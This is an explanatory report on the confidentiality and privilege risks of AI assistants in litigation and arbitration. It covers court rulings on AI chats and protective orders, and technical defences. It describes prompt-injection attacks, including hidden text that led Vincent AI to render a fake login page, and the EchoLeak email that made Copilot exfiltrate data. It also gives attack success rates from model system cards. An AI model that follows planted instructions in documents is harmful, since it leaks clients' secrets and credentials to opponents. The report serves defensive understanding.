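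Some expect codes of practice to deal with most leaks to third parties over time. That is plausible for leaks through access rights and logs, which a careful administrator can set correctly, but less plausible for leaks caused by planted text, which no setting reliably blocks.

Training on customers' documents could spread facts furthest, since one trained model may serve every customer. Calder and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted passages of training text from commercial models. This is a laboratory result, and most of the text those models learned from was public. Models are most likely to reproduce passages that occur many times in their training data, so a memo that appears once would probably not come out word for word. A small model trained only on one firm's old cases is more worrying, because each document makes up a much larger share of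 its training data.

The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator has already been trained on case material, but that doesn't mean it repeats facts from past awards.

### When one system holds both sides' secrets

Law firms often specialise in an industry, so they act for companies whose interests conflict. A firm known for construction work might defend the hospital owner while advising a different contractor in a claim against another hospital. Firms set up information barriers to keep the two teams and their files apart.

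A shared assistant can leak confidential information across a barrier without showing anyone a document. If the second team asks what a reasonable settlement would be, the assistant might answer 60% of the claim, a figure it took from the hospital owner's private instructions. Because the figure looks like general advice, the team wouldn't realise it had learned the owner's secret, and so couldn't report the leak.

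Information barriers also have an unavoidable gap, because a firm has to search all its matters for conflicts before accepting a client, including those behind barriers. Filevine's announcement lists conflict checks among the records its assistant can reach, though this isn't evidence of a fault. These records can themselves be secret, since they may name a company that is still deciding whether to sue.

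In a large dispute, both parties and the tribunal may use the same provider. vLex, a legal research company, advertised eight of the top ten global law firms as customers, according to PromptArmor's *Screen takeover attack in vLex (legal AI acquired for $1B)*. Each customer has a separate account, so sharing a provider doesn't by itself give one party's lawyers access to the other's files.

If the contractor, the owner and the tribunal all use the same provider, they depend on that company's software to keep their files separate. A failure could expose both parties' strategies and the tribunal's notes together, and each party's opponent already has a valid account. Using three providers would avoid this, but is probably worse for most disputes, because more companies would hold case material and each has its own staff and suppliers who might expose it.

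Permission filters don't help with a mediator's assistant, because the mediator is allowed to see everything. Suppose the owner has said privately that it would pay up to 4 million, and the contractor has said privately that it would accept 3 million. The mediator asks the assistant to draft a message encouraging the contractor to be flexible. A bad draft would mention the 4 million. A draft that suggested 3.5 million could also leak the owner's limit, though less obviously, because a contractor who guesses that this is the midpoint can work out the limit.

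Mediators can accidentally reveal one side's confidential figures to the other, but they usually remember which side told them what. An assistant given both sides' notes together may not reliably track which side each detail came from. The mediator could keep the figures apart by using a separate workspace for each party, but then couldn't ask the assistant where the two positions overlap, which may be the main reason to use it.

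Assistants that black out confidential passages before a party hands over its documents may also leak material. Like the concerns about law firms, shared providers and mediators, this one rests on argument, but the risk is more direct because the assistant's output goes to the opponent. If the assistant misses one line of legal advice in a 90-page document, the other side receives it. Calder and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which a user manipulates a police redaction system to change what it removes.

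### A fake login page in a legal research tool

vLex's assistant, Vincent AI, does legal research and analyses documents that lawyers upload. PromptArmor's researchers gave it a document with hidden text disguised as a quotation from a witness, then asked it to list the direct quotations. Vincent AI repeated the hidden text along with the rest. The user's browser treated part of that answer as web content and displayed it, so a copy of the vLex login page appeared over the chat. Anything a user typed there went to the attacker's server.

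The researchers also got code to run in the user's browser, where it displayed the user's session cookies. These small pieces of data keep a person logged in, and someone who copies them may be able to use the account without a password. According to PromptArmor, an attacker could have acted as the user and read client data in the account, or sent data out without the user clicking anything. Because vLex stored the chats, the code could have run again whenever the user reopened the conversation.

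PromptArmor demonstrated the fake login page and the running code, but not the theft of a client's file. It also did not find that one vLex customer's data could reach another customer, or that an attacker could run code on vLex's own servers. vLex fixed the flaws before PromptArmor published them.

The users at risk were those who gave Vincent AI a document from someone they had no reason to trust. *The Court Prompt Injection Was the Harmless One* (Lee and Wood, 2026) dates the test to December 2025 and reports that more than 200,000 firms, bar associations and governments used the platform. That figure covers all customers, a much larger group than the people who uploaded a suspicious document.

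PromptArmor advised customers to limit who can see any collection that might contain untrusted documents, and to stop staff uploading files from unverified sources on the internet. Limiting access makes sense for a law firm because vLex let users make a collection visible to the whole organisation, so a planted exhibit could have affected colleagues working on other matters. The ban on unverified uploads would not cover the main danger in a lawsuit, which is the opponent's documents, because they come from a known source.

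### An email that needed no click

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a worker's emails and files. Aim Labs, a group of security researchers, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, its search could retrieve that email along with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot put confidential details into web content in its answer. The employee's software loaded that content automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

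The employee didn't have to click anything, so specialists call this a zero-click flaw. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past a filter for planted instructions, a step that removed links from answers, and a limit on which websites the software could contact. Each of these safeguards would have stopped a cruder attempt. At most, the user would have seen what looked like a broken link or picture.

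Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before Aim Labs published it, and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of someone using prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use, which is true only if a demonstration by researchers counts.

The basic method was not new either. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024, that also started with an email but needed the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. In June 2025, Aim Labs' researchers said EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The lack of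 a click was the important change because training staff not to click on strange links would not have prevented the attack.

Lawyers are very exposed to this type of attack because their opponents email them regularly. If the hospital owner's lawyer had used an assistant with the same flaw, an email from the contractor's side could have extracted whatever the assistant had gathered for its answer, possibly including the lawyer's private view of how strong the limitation defence was. A contractor's lawyer would risk a lot by sending such an email under a real name. A stranger, or an employee of the contractor using an anonymous account, would risk less.

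### What the assistant can do with its answer

Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. A lawyer's AI assistant can hardly avoid the first two, because it handles the client's file alongside the opponent's documents. The people who design and configure the assistant largely determine whether it can also send data out.

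An assistant that returns only plain text cannot send anything to an outsider itself. Planted text can still distort its summary, and a lawyer might copy a secret from its answer into a letter, but a person has to send the letter. An assistant with extra capabilities can disclose material without a person sending it.

| What the assistant can do | What planted text could cause | Does a lawyer need it to review documents? |
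|---|---|---|
| Return plain text | A distorted answer, or a secret that the user passes on unknowingly | Yes |
| Display clickable links | Data leaves if the user clicks | Useful for opening a source |
| Load web content automatically | Data leaves without a click | Rarely |
| Run code inside an answer | A fake login page, or someone else using the account | No |
| Edit shared files | Altered drafts, or secrets copied into a file that others can open | No, but useful for drafting |
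| Send messages or operate other systems | Files leave in the user's name | No |

Few of an assistant's riskier powers help it read an opponent's exhibits. A firm could, for example, let its assistant send email when it schedules meetings but not when it reviews evidence.

Removing one of an assistant's capabilities can also protect users when nobody has detected the planted text. *Trust No AI* reports that Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in Amazon Q for Business, its assistant for companies, by no longer displaying links. Users lost some convenience, but attackers could no longer use a displayed link to get data out.

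Asking the user to approve an action is a weaker protection, and it works only if the software waits for an answer. The assistant in Notion, a service for notes and shared documents, saved its edits before the user approved them. According to PromptArmor's *Notion AI*, this let data leave even if the user then refused. Notion has since fixed this.

Lee and Wood of the law firm Jones Walker advise firms to rank AI tools by what they can execute rather than by what they can read. They compare three cases of hidden text: one in Connecticut that no AI processed, one in Brazil that Galileu blocked, and one that reached Vincent AI. They consider the courtroom attempts less dangerous than the Vincent AI case, because Vincent AI could turn a hidden paragraph into a fake login page.

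The ranking is useful for preventing theft, but it understates the harm plain text can do. An assistant limited to plain text couldn't have shown the fake login page, but it could omit the hospital owner's limitation defence, which might harm the owner far more than a stolen password. An assistant with access to one matter can leak only that matter's secrets, whereas one connected to the whole firm's files could leak every client's.

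Lee and Wood also recommend checking documents as they enter the system rather than answers as they leave. They are right that an answer may not reveal whose instructions the model followed. But a firm trying to prevent theft has good reason to control both what enters the system and what leaves it, as Amazon's fix shows. EchoLeak's planted email got past the check on incoming text, and a stricter limit on outgoing web traffic could still have stopped the data from leaving.

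### Breaking into a supplier

An attacker may not need the assistant if the company behind it has other systems that are easier to break into. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup only months old, said its AI agents had taken under 12 hours to find a way into internal systems at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Cathedral was working under an Anthropic programme that allows outside researchers to look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

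Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. These systems contained business contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral did not reach customers' messages to the models or the models' replies. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

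Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that the company had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Cathedral says ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated what the findings mean for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a major problem in how Anthropic manages its software suppliers.

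For a law firm, a leak of contact details is much less serious than a leak of conversations, but an attacker could still use the details to write a convincing fake email to the right person or to learn which provider an opponent uses. Case material can also end up outside the systems that protect conversations. If a lawyer asks a provider for help and attaches a screenshot of a faulty summary, part of the case may be stored in the provider's customer-service software.

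A breach at DocketWise, another legal supplier, exposed personal information about 116,666 people. Immigration lawyers use its case software for asylum applications, visa petitions and passport details. Since September 2025, an intruder had been inside the process that moves data into the platform, but the lawyers learned of it only in April 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When Your Legal Tech Vendor Gets Breached*.

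This type of breach can happen whether or not a firm uses AI. But a firm that adopts a new assistant often has to copy years of case files into it. The copies need as much protection as the originals, but they are easy to forget once the assistant is working.

### Has an opponent received secrets this way?

None of these incidents shows one party's secrets reaching its opponent through an AI assistant. Researchers reported the Vincent AI, EchoLeak, Slack and Notion flaws to the companies. Schapiro could reach a real law firm's files but stopped and told Filevine. The DocketWise breach exposed real people's data, but the intruder got in through a data-transfer process, not an AI assistant.

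This is only mildly reassuring, because such a leak would be hard to recognise. An opponent who stole a secret would keep quiet about it, and one who received it by accident might not realise they had. Under American professional rules, a lawyer who receives a document and knows or should know that it was sent by mistake must notify the sender. But a settlement figure in an assistant's draft doesn't look like somebody else's document, so the lawyer may have no reason to think the rule applies.

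The party whose secret leaked would also have trouble proving it. The hospital owner might notice that the contractor refused every offer until the owner reached its secret limit of 4 million. That would be suspicious, but skilled negotiators sometimes guess the other side's limit. A record of which passages the contractor's assistant retrieved before each answer would be better evidence. If anyone had kept that record, the contractor and its provider would hold it, and the owner would probably need a court order to see it.

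## What happens to confidentiality and privilege when a provider holds the material?

A party can lose legal protection for a document by giving it to an AI provider, even if nobody steals it. Some protections depend on keeping the document among a few people, and uploading it adds the provider to that group. The upload also creates another copy that a court can order someone to hand over. If the document came from the opponent, uploading it may break a court order.

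### What each protection covers

Attorney-client privilege lets a client refuse to reveal confidential communications with a lawyer that were made to get legal advice. It belongs to the client, who usually gives it up by sharing the communication with an outsider. Work product is an American doctrine that protects material prepared for a lawsuit, such as a chronology or notes on a witness. This protection is harder to lose, and Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026) explains that it can survive disclosure to an outsider if the disclosure doesn't make the opponent much more likely to get the material.

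Privilege and work-product protection let a party withhold a document. The duty of confidentiality in arbitration restricts what people may do with documents they have already received. This duty can come from the parties' contract, the arbitration rules they chose or national law. English law implies such a duty, while American law mostly leaves confidentiality to the parties' agreement.

The hospital owner and its contractor could lose these protections in different ways.

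| Protection | Example | Who loses if it fails | How an upload could cause that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-client privilege | An email from the owner's lawyer on how strong the limitation defence is | The owner | The owner's manager pastes it into a consumer chatbot |
| Work product | Notes by the contractor's lawyer for questioning a witness | The contractor | Only if the upload makes the owner likely to get the notes |
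| Confidentiality in arbitration | The owner's memo on the design change, after the contractor receives it | The owner, through someone else's breach | The contractor's expert uses a tool that the confidentiality terms forbid |

### Two rulings on the same day

On 10 February 2026, two American judges reached opposite results on whether an opponent could see a person's chats with an AI assistant.

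The New York case was the prosecution of Bradley Heppner, a former executive accused of defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was the target of the investigation, he used the consumer version of Claude to outline a defence, without any suggestion from his lawyers, and later shared the results with them. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording the chats when they searched his home.

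*United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), the written opinion issued a week later, gave three reasons why the chats weren't privileged. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect them, use them for training and disclose them to third parties, including in litigation. Third, Heppner was not seeking legal advice from Claude, which told prosecutors it couldn't give any. Rakoff thought this third reason was a closer call. The chats weren't work product either, because no lawyer had asked for them and they didn't reflect the lawyers' strategy.

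A footnote in the opinion may matter more to ordinary clients than the main ruling. Heppner's lawyers said that some of what he typed had come from them. Rakoff wrote that even if that information was privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On this view, a client who pastes a lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot for an explanation could lose protection for the email as well as the chat.

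Sohyon Warner was suing her employer for discrimination in Michigan without a lawyer, and the company demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the case. Patti (2026) denied the demand in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*. Its lateness was reason enough, but he also held that her ChatGPT material was protected work product. She could lose that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. He reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so using ChatGPT was not such a disclosure.

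These rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because *Heppner* was mainly about privilege and *Warner* was about work product. But judges do disagree on two points.

The first question is whether work product covers what a party prepares without a lawyer. Rakoff said it doesn't, and declined to follow an earlier decision from his own court. The federal rule for civil cases protects material prepared "by or for" a party. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, a Colorado case, Dominguez Braswell (2026) relied on that wording to protect Archie Morgan, another employee suing without a lawyer. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had lawyers but acted without them.

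They also disagree about whether information loses its confidentiality when someone gives it to a technology company. Dominguez Braswell asked whether everyone with a Gmail account has forfeited their privacy, and thought it reasonable to expect some privacy from an AI tool. Rakoff rejected a similar comparison with online word processors because using one doesn't make a document privileged. That answer seems incomplete, since clients usually worry that the software will destroy an existing privilege, and few people think that typing legal advice into an online document does so. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's result on the ground that an AI assistant acts as a conversation partner, unlike a word processor.

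Two state-court rulings in June favoured protection. In *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas judge privately read the ChatGPT conversations of a company's non-lawyer principal and protected all but a handful of pages. *Everything's Bigger in Texas, Including Work Product Protection for AI Chats* (Kelly, Pencook and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge expressly rejected the other side's reliance on *Heppner*. The ruling challenges *Heppner* more directly than *Warner* does, because companies normally can't appear in court without a lawyer. The next day in New York, Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, cancelled a subpoena that asked OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers of a defendant without a lawyer.

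All these decisions are from trial courts, and Kelly and colleagues found no appeal ruling by early June. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out that *Heppner* also left open whether a lawyer's own AI use is protected and whether a non-public tool would change the result. Rakoff suggested that a client who used Claude on a lawyer's instructions might have a better claim, because Claude might then count as the lawyer's agent.

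Paying for a business account doesn't guarantee privilege. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning in *Heppner* extends to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. If the hospital's project manager asks the company's secure assistant whether the limitation defence will work, the contract may keep the question confidential, but privilege may not apply because no lawyer took part.

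### Uploading the opponent's documents

Morgan could keep his chats secret, but he had to name his AI tool. He appeared to have put V2X's confidential documents into it, and V2X was entitled to know where they had gone. The judge also added a clause to the protective order. Nobody may put confidential information into an AI tool unless a contract meets these conditions:

- The provider may not store or use the material to train or improve its model.
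- It may disclose the material only where the service requires this, and only to companies bound by equally strict terms.
- It must delete the material on request.

A party relying on such a contract has to keep written proof of its terms. Dominguez Braswell accepted that this would rule out most free or cheap tools, which hurts people without lawyers. She therefore cautioned both sides against marking too many documents confidential.

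Five days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas had gone further in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Inc*, a pollution suit by residents near a chemical plant against its current and former owners. The court barred both sides from putting any document received in discovery into an "open" AI tool, even a document nobody had marked confidential. A party may use a closed tool, but it must first give notice and let the others object, and it must delete the material when the case ends.

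The court accepted that material used to train an open tool is practically impossible to remove. It also cited European privacy law and the risk of exposing critical infrastructure. The plaintiffs called these fears speculative and noted that the defendants had offered no expert evidence. The plaintiffs themselves gave no figures for the extra cost of closed tools.

Oddly, the ruling lets a party post a non-confidential document on a public website but not upload it to ChatGPT. The court reasoned that AI tools could make information available on a much larger scale and that nobody can effectively take it back, but material on a public website is also hard to take back. The court's better argument was that companies would produce fewer documents, or redact more, if they expected the other side to upload everything.

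Litigants already dispute what counts as an upload. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, Tillman, a trademark defendant without a lawyer, gave OpenAI's Codex program access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. On 2 December, a judge ruled that giving access counted as submitting the files, according to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026). Tillman had not first certified in writing the safeguards that the protective order required, and he conceded that the program had reviewed an expert report.

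The judge was right to look beyond where the files were stored. When an assistant's model runs on the provider's computers, the assistant must send text there before the model can process it. A lawyer who connects an assistant to a folder may therefore disclose documents without selecting each one.

A court can also protect a party's chats and still require the party to disclose a breach. The Texas judge in *Tate* protected most of the conversations but ordered the company to list the discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT, by page number where possible. He also flagged possible violations of the protective order.

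### What the provider keeps

How long a provider keeps material depends on the product and the user's settings. When Anthropic changed its consumer terms in autumn 2025, it let users choose whether their chats could train future models. It kept chats for up to five years if the user agreed and normally for 30 days otherwise. Under its 2025 terms, OpenAI would normally erase a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. It also kept material sent through its developer interface for up to 30 days to check for abuse.

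When a provider checks for abuse, software usually screens the material first and flags anything suspicious for staff, who may then read part of a case file. A file about a poisoning or a computer break-in is probably more likely to be flagged than one about delays in building a hospital, even though the lawyers in both cases are doing ordinary work. Google has told users of its consumer Gemini app that it may keep chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

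A court order can override a provider's promise to delete user data. In May 2025, in *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output it would otherwise have erased, including conversations users had deleted. Most of those users had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The order didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, or developers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their material.

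OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep what it had already saved under the order, and to keep preserving chats from certain accounts that the newspaper had identified. If a lawyer deleted a client's settlement figure from ChatGPT that summer, OpenAI may still have kept a copy.

The court later made OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite objections about users' privacy. Removing names offers limited protection to legal material, because a question about an eight-month delay at a particular hospital could identify the dispute without naming anyone.

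Prosecutors and regulators can also demand records from a provider, and opponents can try to get them. The subpoena in *Assini* failed, but the judge said that a further order could require OpenAI to provide records. An opponent may not need the provider, because it can ask the user for the same chats, as Warner's employer did.

### What a business contract changes

The strictest contracts offer zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers. The exceptions vary by provider, according to Robinson's *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (2026). Ordinary business contracts fall between these and consumer accounts, usually barring training on customer data by default but allowing some storage.

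| Question | Typical consumer account | Business contract with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|
| Can the provider train on the material? | Often, depending on the user's settings | No |
| How long does the provider keep it? | Until the user deletes it and for some weeks after, or for years in some cases | It doesn't store prompts or answers, apart from the exceptions |
| Can its staff read it? | Yes, if a check flags it | Rarely, because little remains to read |
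| Can a court demand it? | Yes | Yes, if any of it still exists |
| Does it meet the *Morgan* clause? | Almost certainly not | Probably, if the terms on disclosure and deletion are also right |

*Morgan* and *Jeffries* both restrict training and require a way to delete confidential material, but neither requires the provider to discard everything at once. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) overstates these rulings when it advises that courts are requiring zero data retention for material under protective orders. A firm that needs an assistant to keep 200,000 pages searchable for a year could not work under zero retention, because the provider has to store the files.

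A lawyer can't rely on a product's label alone. Kelly and colleagues advise checking what the contract permits, including how the provider's own suppliers may use the material. An assistant built by one company may send text to a model run by another, so a lawyer has to check both companies' terms. Because those terms change, it is sensible to save a copy of the version in force on the day of the upload.

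Even a good contract doesn't fully protect documents that came from the opponent. The contractor's law firm signs it with the provider, so the hospital owner usually can't enforce it, even though the provider now holds the owner's memo. If the provider breaks its promise, the law firm can claim damages, but only after the secret is out. A contract about storage also doesn't protect against planted text or wrong permissions.

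Deleting everything also destroys useful evidence. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US Attorney General told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records reliably show what its AI systems did, and whether the company can justify zero data retention. The memo creates no new legal duties. Parties to a dispute also need records to check what happened when they suspect that planted text distorted a summary.

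A law firm can avoid much of this conflict by keeping its own log and having the provider keep nothing. The provider then has no archive that outsiders could steal or subpoena, and the firm can still reconstruct what happened. The firm has to protect that log like the rest of the case file, and an opponent may ask to see it.

### Prompts as evidence

People often write to an assistant more frankly than they would in a letter. A lawyer might ask which of the client's witnesses seems least believable, or whether a defence is worth the cost of arguing. These questions could later show what the lawyer knew and when.

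Expert witnesses are the most exposed, because the other side is entitled to question their methods. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert, the historian Naomi Oreskes, worked with a researcher who used GPT-4o to filter documents. The federal court order for the AI prompts had been on hold but took effect again in November.

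Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the judge treated the prompts as part of the basis for the expert's opinions, because they helped determine which documents the expert read. The group must hand them over by 18 December. If nobody stored the experimental prompts, as the group says, the other side may never learn what the filter left out. The parties' 2024 agreement on which expert materials to exchange didn't mention AI.

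A lawyer's own prompts have much stronger protection, but a later dispute can remove that protection. Suppose the hospital owner loses the arbitration and sues its law firm for neglecting the limitation defence. The firm's advice is the subject of the new case, so the owner can hardly withhold it from the firm or the court. A prompt in which the lawyer asked whether to drop the defence could become the most important document in the case.

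Stored prompts can also remain after the company that collected them fails. Character.AI, a consumer chatbot service, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in December it said that adult users' data would go to the buyer of its platform, subject to court approval. A provider of legal AI tools could fail in the same way. Contract terms on deletion may help, but having the material deleted when a case ends is safer for a law firm than having to enforce those terms against a bankrupt company.

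### Who has to agree to the tool?

Some lawyers think each party should approve any AI tool that will hold its documents, because that party would suffer most from a leak but someone else chose the provider. The party may also have a specific reason to object. For example, the hospital owner might be suing the same provider in another case.

The opposite view is that a secure AI tool needs no more consent than a cloud drive. According to Security Boulevard, lawyers once worried about email and cloud storage too, until courts settled on asking whether lawyers had taken reasonable care. Law firms don't normally ask an opponent to approve their email service. Asking for consent to every AI tool could also reveal how a firm works and give the opponent a way to cause delay.

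Morgan similarly alleged that V2X had withheld an overdue insurance policy to make him accept limits on his AI use, while its own lawyers used AI and cloud systems. The parties settled that dispute before the judge ruled on it.

The court in *Jeffries* requires notice and a chance to object before a party uses a particular tool, but *Morgan* requires neither if the party has the right contract and can prove it. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a party should have to name its tool only by agreement, under a court order, or after a reasonable request about protected material it has entered into an AI tool.

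An assistant is comparable to a cloud drive when it stores a file, but it may also follow instructions planted in the file, leave out part of it or use it in an answer about another case. For an opponent's confidential documents, the best rule seems to be that a party gives notice before using an assistant on them and allows a short period to object. The owner can then raise a real problem, and a judge or tribunal can overrule an objection made only to cause trouble. A party shouldn't need the opponent's approval to use an assistant on its own documents, though the lawyer may need the client's.

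Consent matters more when an arbitrator or mediator uses the tool, because the parties can't easily take their documents elsewhere if they dislike the provider. Asking for consent at the first procedural meeting would take a few minutes. A party might fear that refusing would annoy the arbitrator, so the institution running the arbitration could ask each side privately and tell the arbitrator only whether both agreed.

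## Which technical defences help, and what do they miss?

A court or law firm can protect an AI assistant when a file comes in, while the model reads it, when the answer comes out, and in how it stores case material. The available defences are much better at stopping theft than slanted summaries, because software can't easily recognise when a summary leaves something out.

### Sorting the text before the model reads it

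The CNJ's June note contains the most detailed public plan for ingestion. It recommends that software record each passage's source document and page, its position on the page, its font size and colour, its contrast with the background, its layer, and anything covering it.

The software can then send the model the text that a person would see in ordinary reading. It keeps suspect text, such as white or tiny type, comments, hidden layers and words beyond the edge of the page, out of the model's main input.

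The CNJ wants courts to keep a record of any suspect text they remove, because the text may be evidence of an attempt to manipulate the case. The software should save the passage, log its page and the technical reason for removing it, and let a person review it. The CNJ prefers to give this job to a separate system, so that the tool writing the summary never handles the raw file.

The note gives no test results, but its reasoning is sound because a model can't follow words it never receives. That is probably why DeepSeek-V3 didn't follow the instructions written in white text in the exam test. Galileu handled the Parauapebas petition in the same way.

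The plan's main gap is visible text, such as an instruction in ordinary black type or a false statement in a forged site diary. Sorting also can't repair a document that a witness's own AI tool distorted before the lawyer received it.

Law firms have a further problem, because hidden material is often evidence. A comment in a draft contract may show what the parties meant, and a hidden spreadsheet column may contain the real cost of a delay. A court can reasonably ignore hidden material in a petition, because the arguments in a petition should be visible. But if the contractor's assistant reads only the visible text of the hospital owner's files, it may miss the best evidence in them. The firm needs a way to search the suspect hidden text separately, and a person to check the results.

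A firm could instead convert every page to an image and extract the text with recognition software, so that the model receives roughly what a person would see. This takes longer and costs more for 200,000 pages, and a recognition error can change a date or a sum of money.

### Training the model and marking the document

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by showing them documents with planted instructions and rewarding them for continuing with the user's task. The company that builds the assistant can also mark the document's text, for example with tags, to help the model distinguish it from the lawyer's question. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre notes that Microsoft found marking made attacks harder, but warns that both methods are attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

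Warning the model is weak protection on its own, at least for older models. *MINE* (2026) tested several defences on Llama 3.1 70B, a downloadable model from 2024, as it answered questions about documents containing planted text. The attacker knew how the paper's own defence worked. With two kinds of written warning, the attack still succeeded in 61% and 80% of trials, and in more than 97% when the documents were longer.

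Two other defences in the test had low attack success rates, but only because they discarded the document. With these defences, the model answered only 6% and 10% of the questions correctly. Discarding the document would benefit an opponent who wants a damaging memo overlooked, so a test of any defence should also measure whether the assistant can still perform its task.

The paper's own method removes passages that seem irrelevant to the question. With this method, the attack succeeded 4.8% of the time and 85% of answers were correct, but on longer documents the attack succeeded 23% of the time and accuracy fell to 65%. The method is also risky in a legal dispute because it could remove an important fact that appears in a document about something else.

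### Current figures for resisting injection

Developers publish test results for new models in reports called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has some of the most detailed figures on prompt injection. Several of the tests use attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions to break AI models. The probes in the table check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it.

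| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attacker's chances | Success without probes | Success with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, known attacks | 15 attempts | 1.0% (at least one attempt works) | Not reported |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 9.3% of attempts | 2.1% of attempts |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | 56.9% of attempts | 12.8% of attempts |
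| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% of attempts |
| Web browsing | 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | 2.6% of attempts | 0%, with a second check on the model's actions |

The same model can therefore look almost immune or quite vulnerable, depending on the test. Known attacks rarely work on it, but the coding attackers were much more successful because Gray Swan had trained them on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic considers these conditions far easier for the attacker than real life, where an attacker usually can't practise on the target and risks discovery with every attempt.

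An opponent in a lawsuit is somewhere in between. They can plant something in any of thousands of exhibits, but they don't normally see how the other side's assistant responds. For a patient attacker, the number of scenarios with at least one success is more informative than the share of attempts that succeed. With the probes on, the stronger coding attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

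All of that attacker's successes came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's software passes some requests on sensitive subjects such as computer security. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Lawyers in a case about a computer break-in might trigger the same switch. But on the mixed tasks the older model did as well as the newer one, so the switch doesn't always weaken the defence.

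Models have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that late in 2025, a strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts, yet the model still outperformed its rivals. In February, the technology site VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attackers got through within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. In the September test of the same kind, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in two of 14 scenarios, or 14%.

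Cheaper models matter too, because a firm may prefer one for reviewing documents in bulk. Pogorelec (2026) described Claude Haiku 5.5's improved resistance to hidden commands in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

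Comparisons between developers are less reliable. On the mixed tasks, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 24–53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan ran the test, but Anthropic chose to publish it, and the companies don't all switch on the same safeguards. VentureBeat compared what four large developers had disclosed by June and found that they used different tests and different kinds of document, so a buyer couldn't compare the figures directly.

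Even one company's figures change as attacks improve. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's mixed tasks as 2.0% after 15 attempts. The rate had risen to 4.8% by September, when the published results included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer Fable in November, so the table's figures are already one version old.

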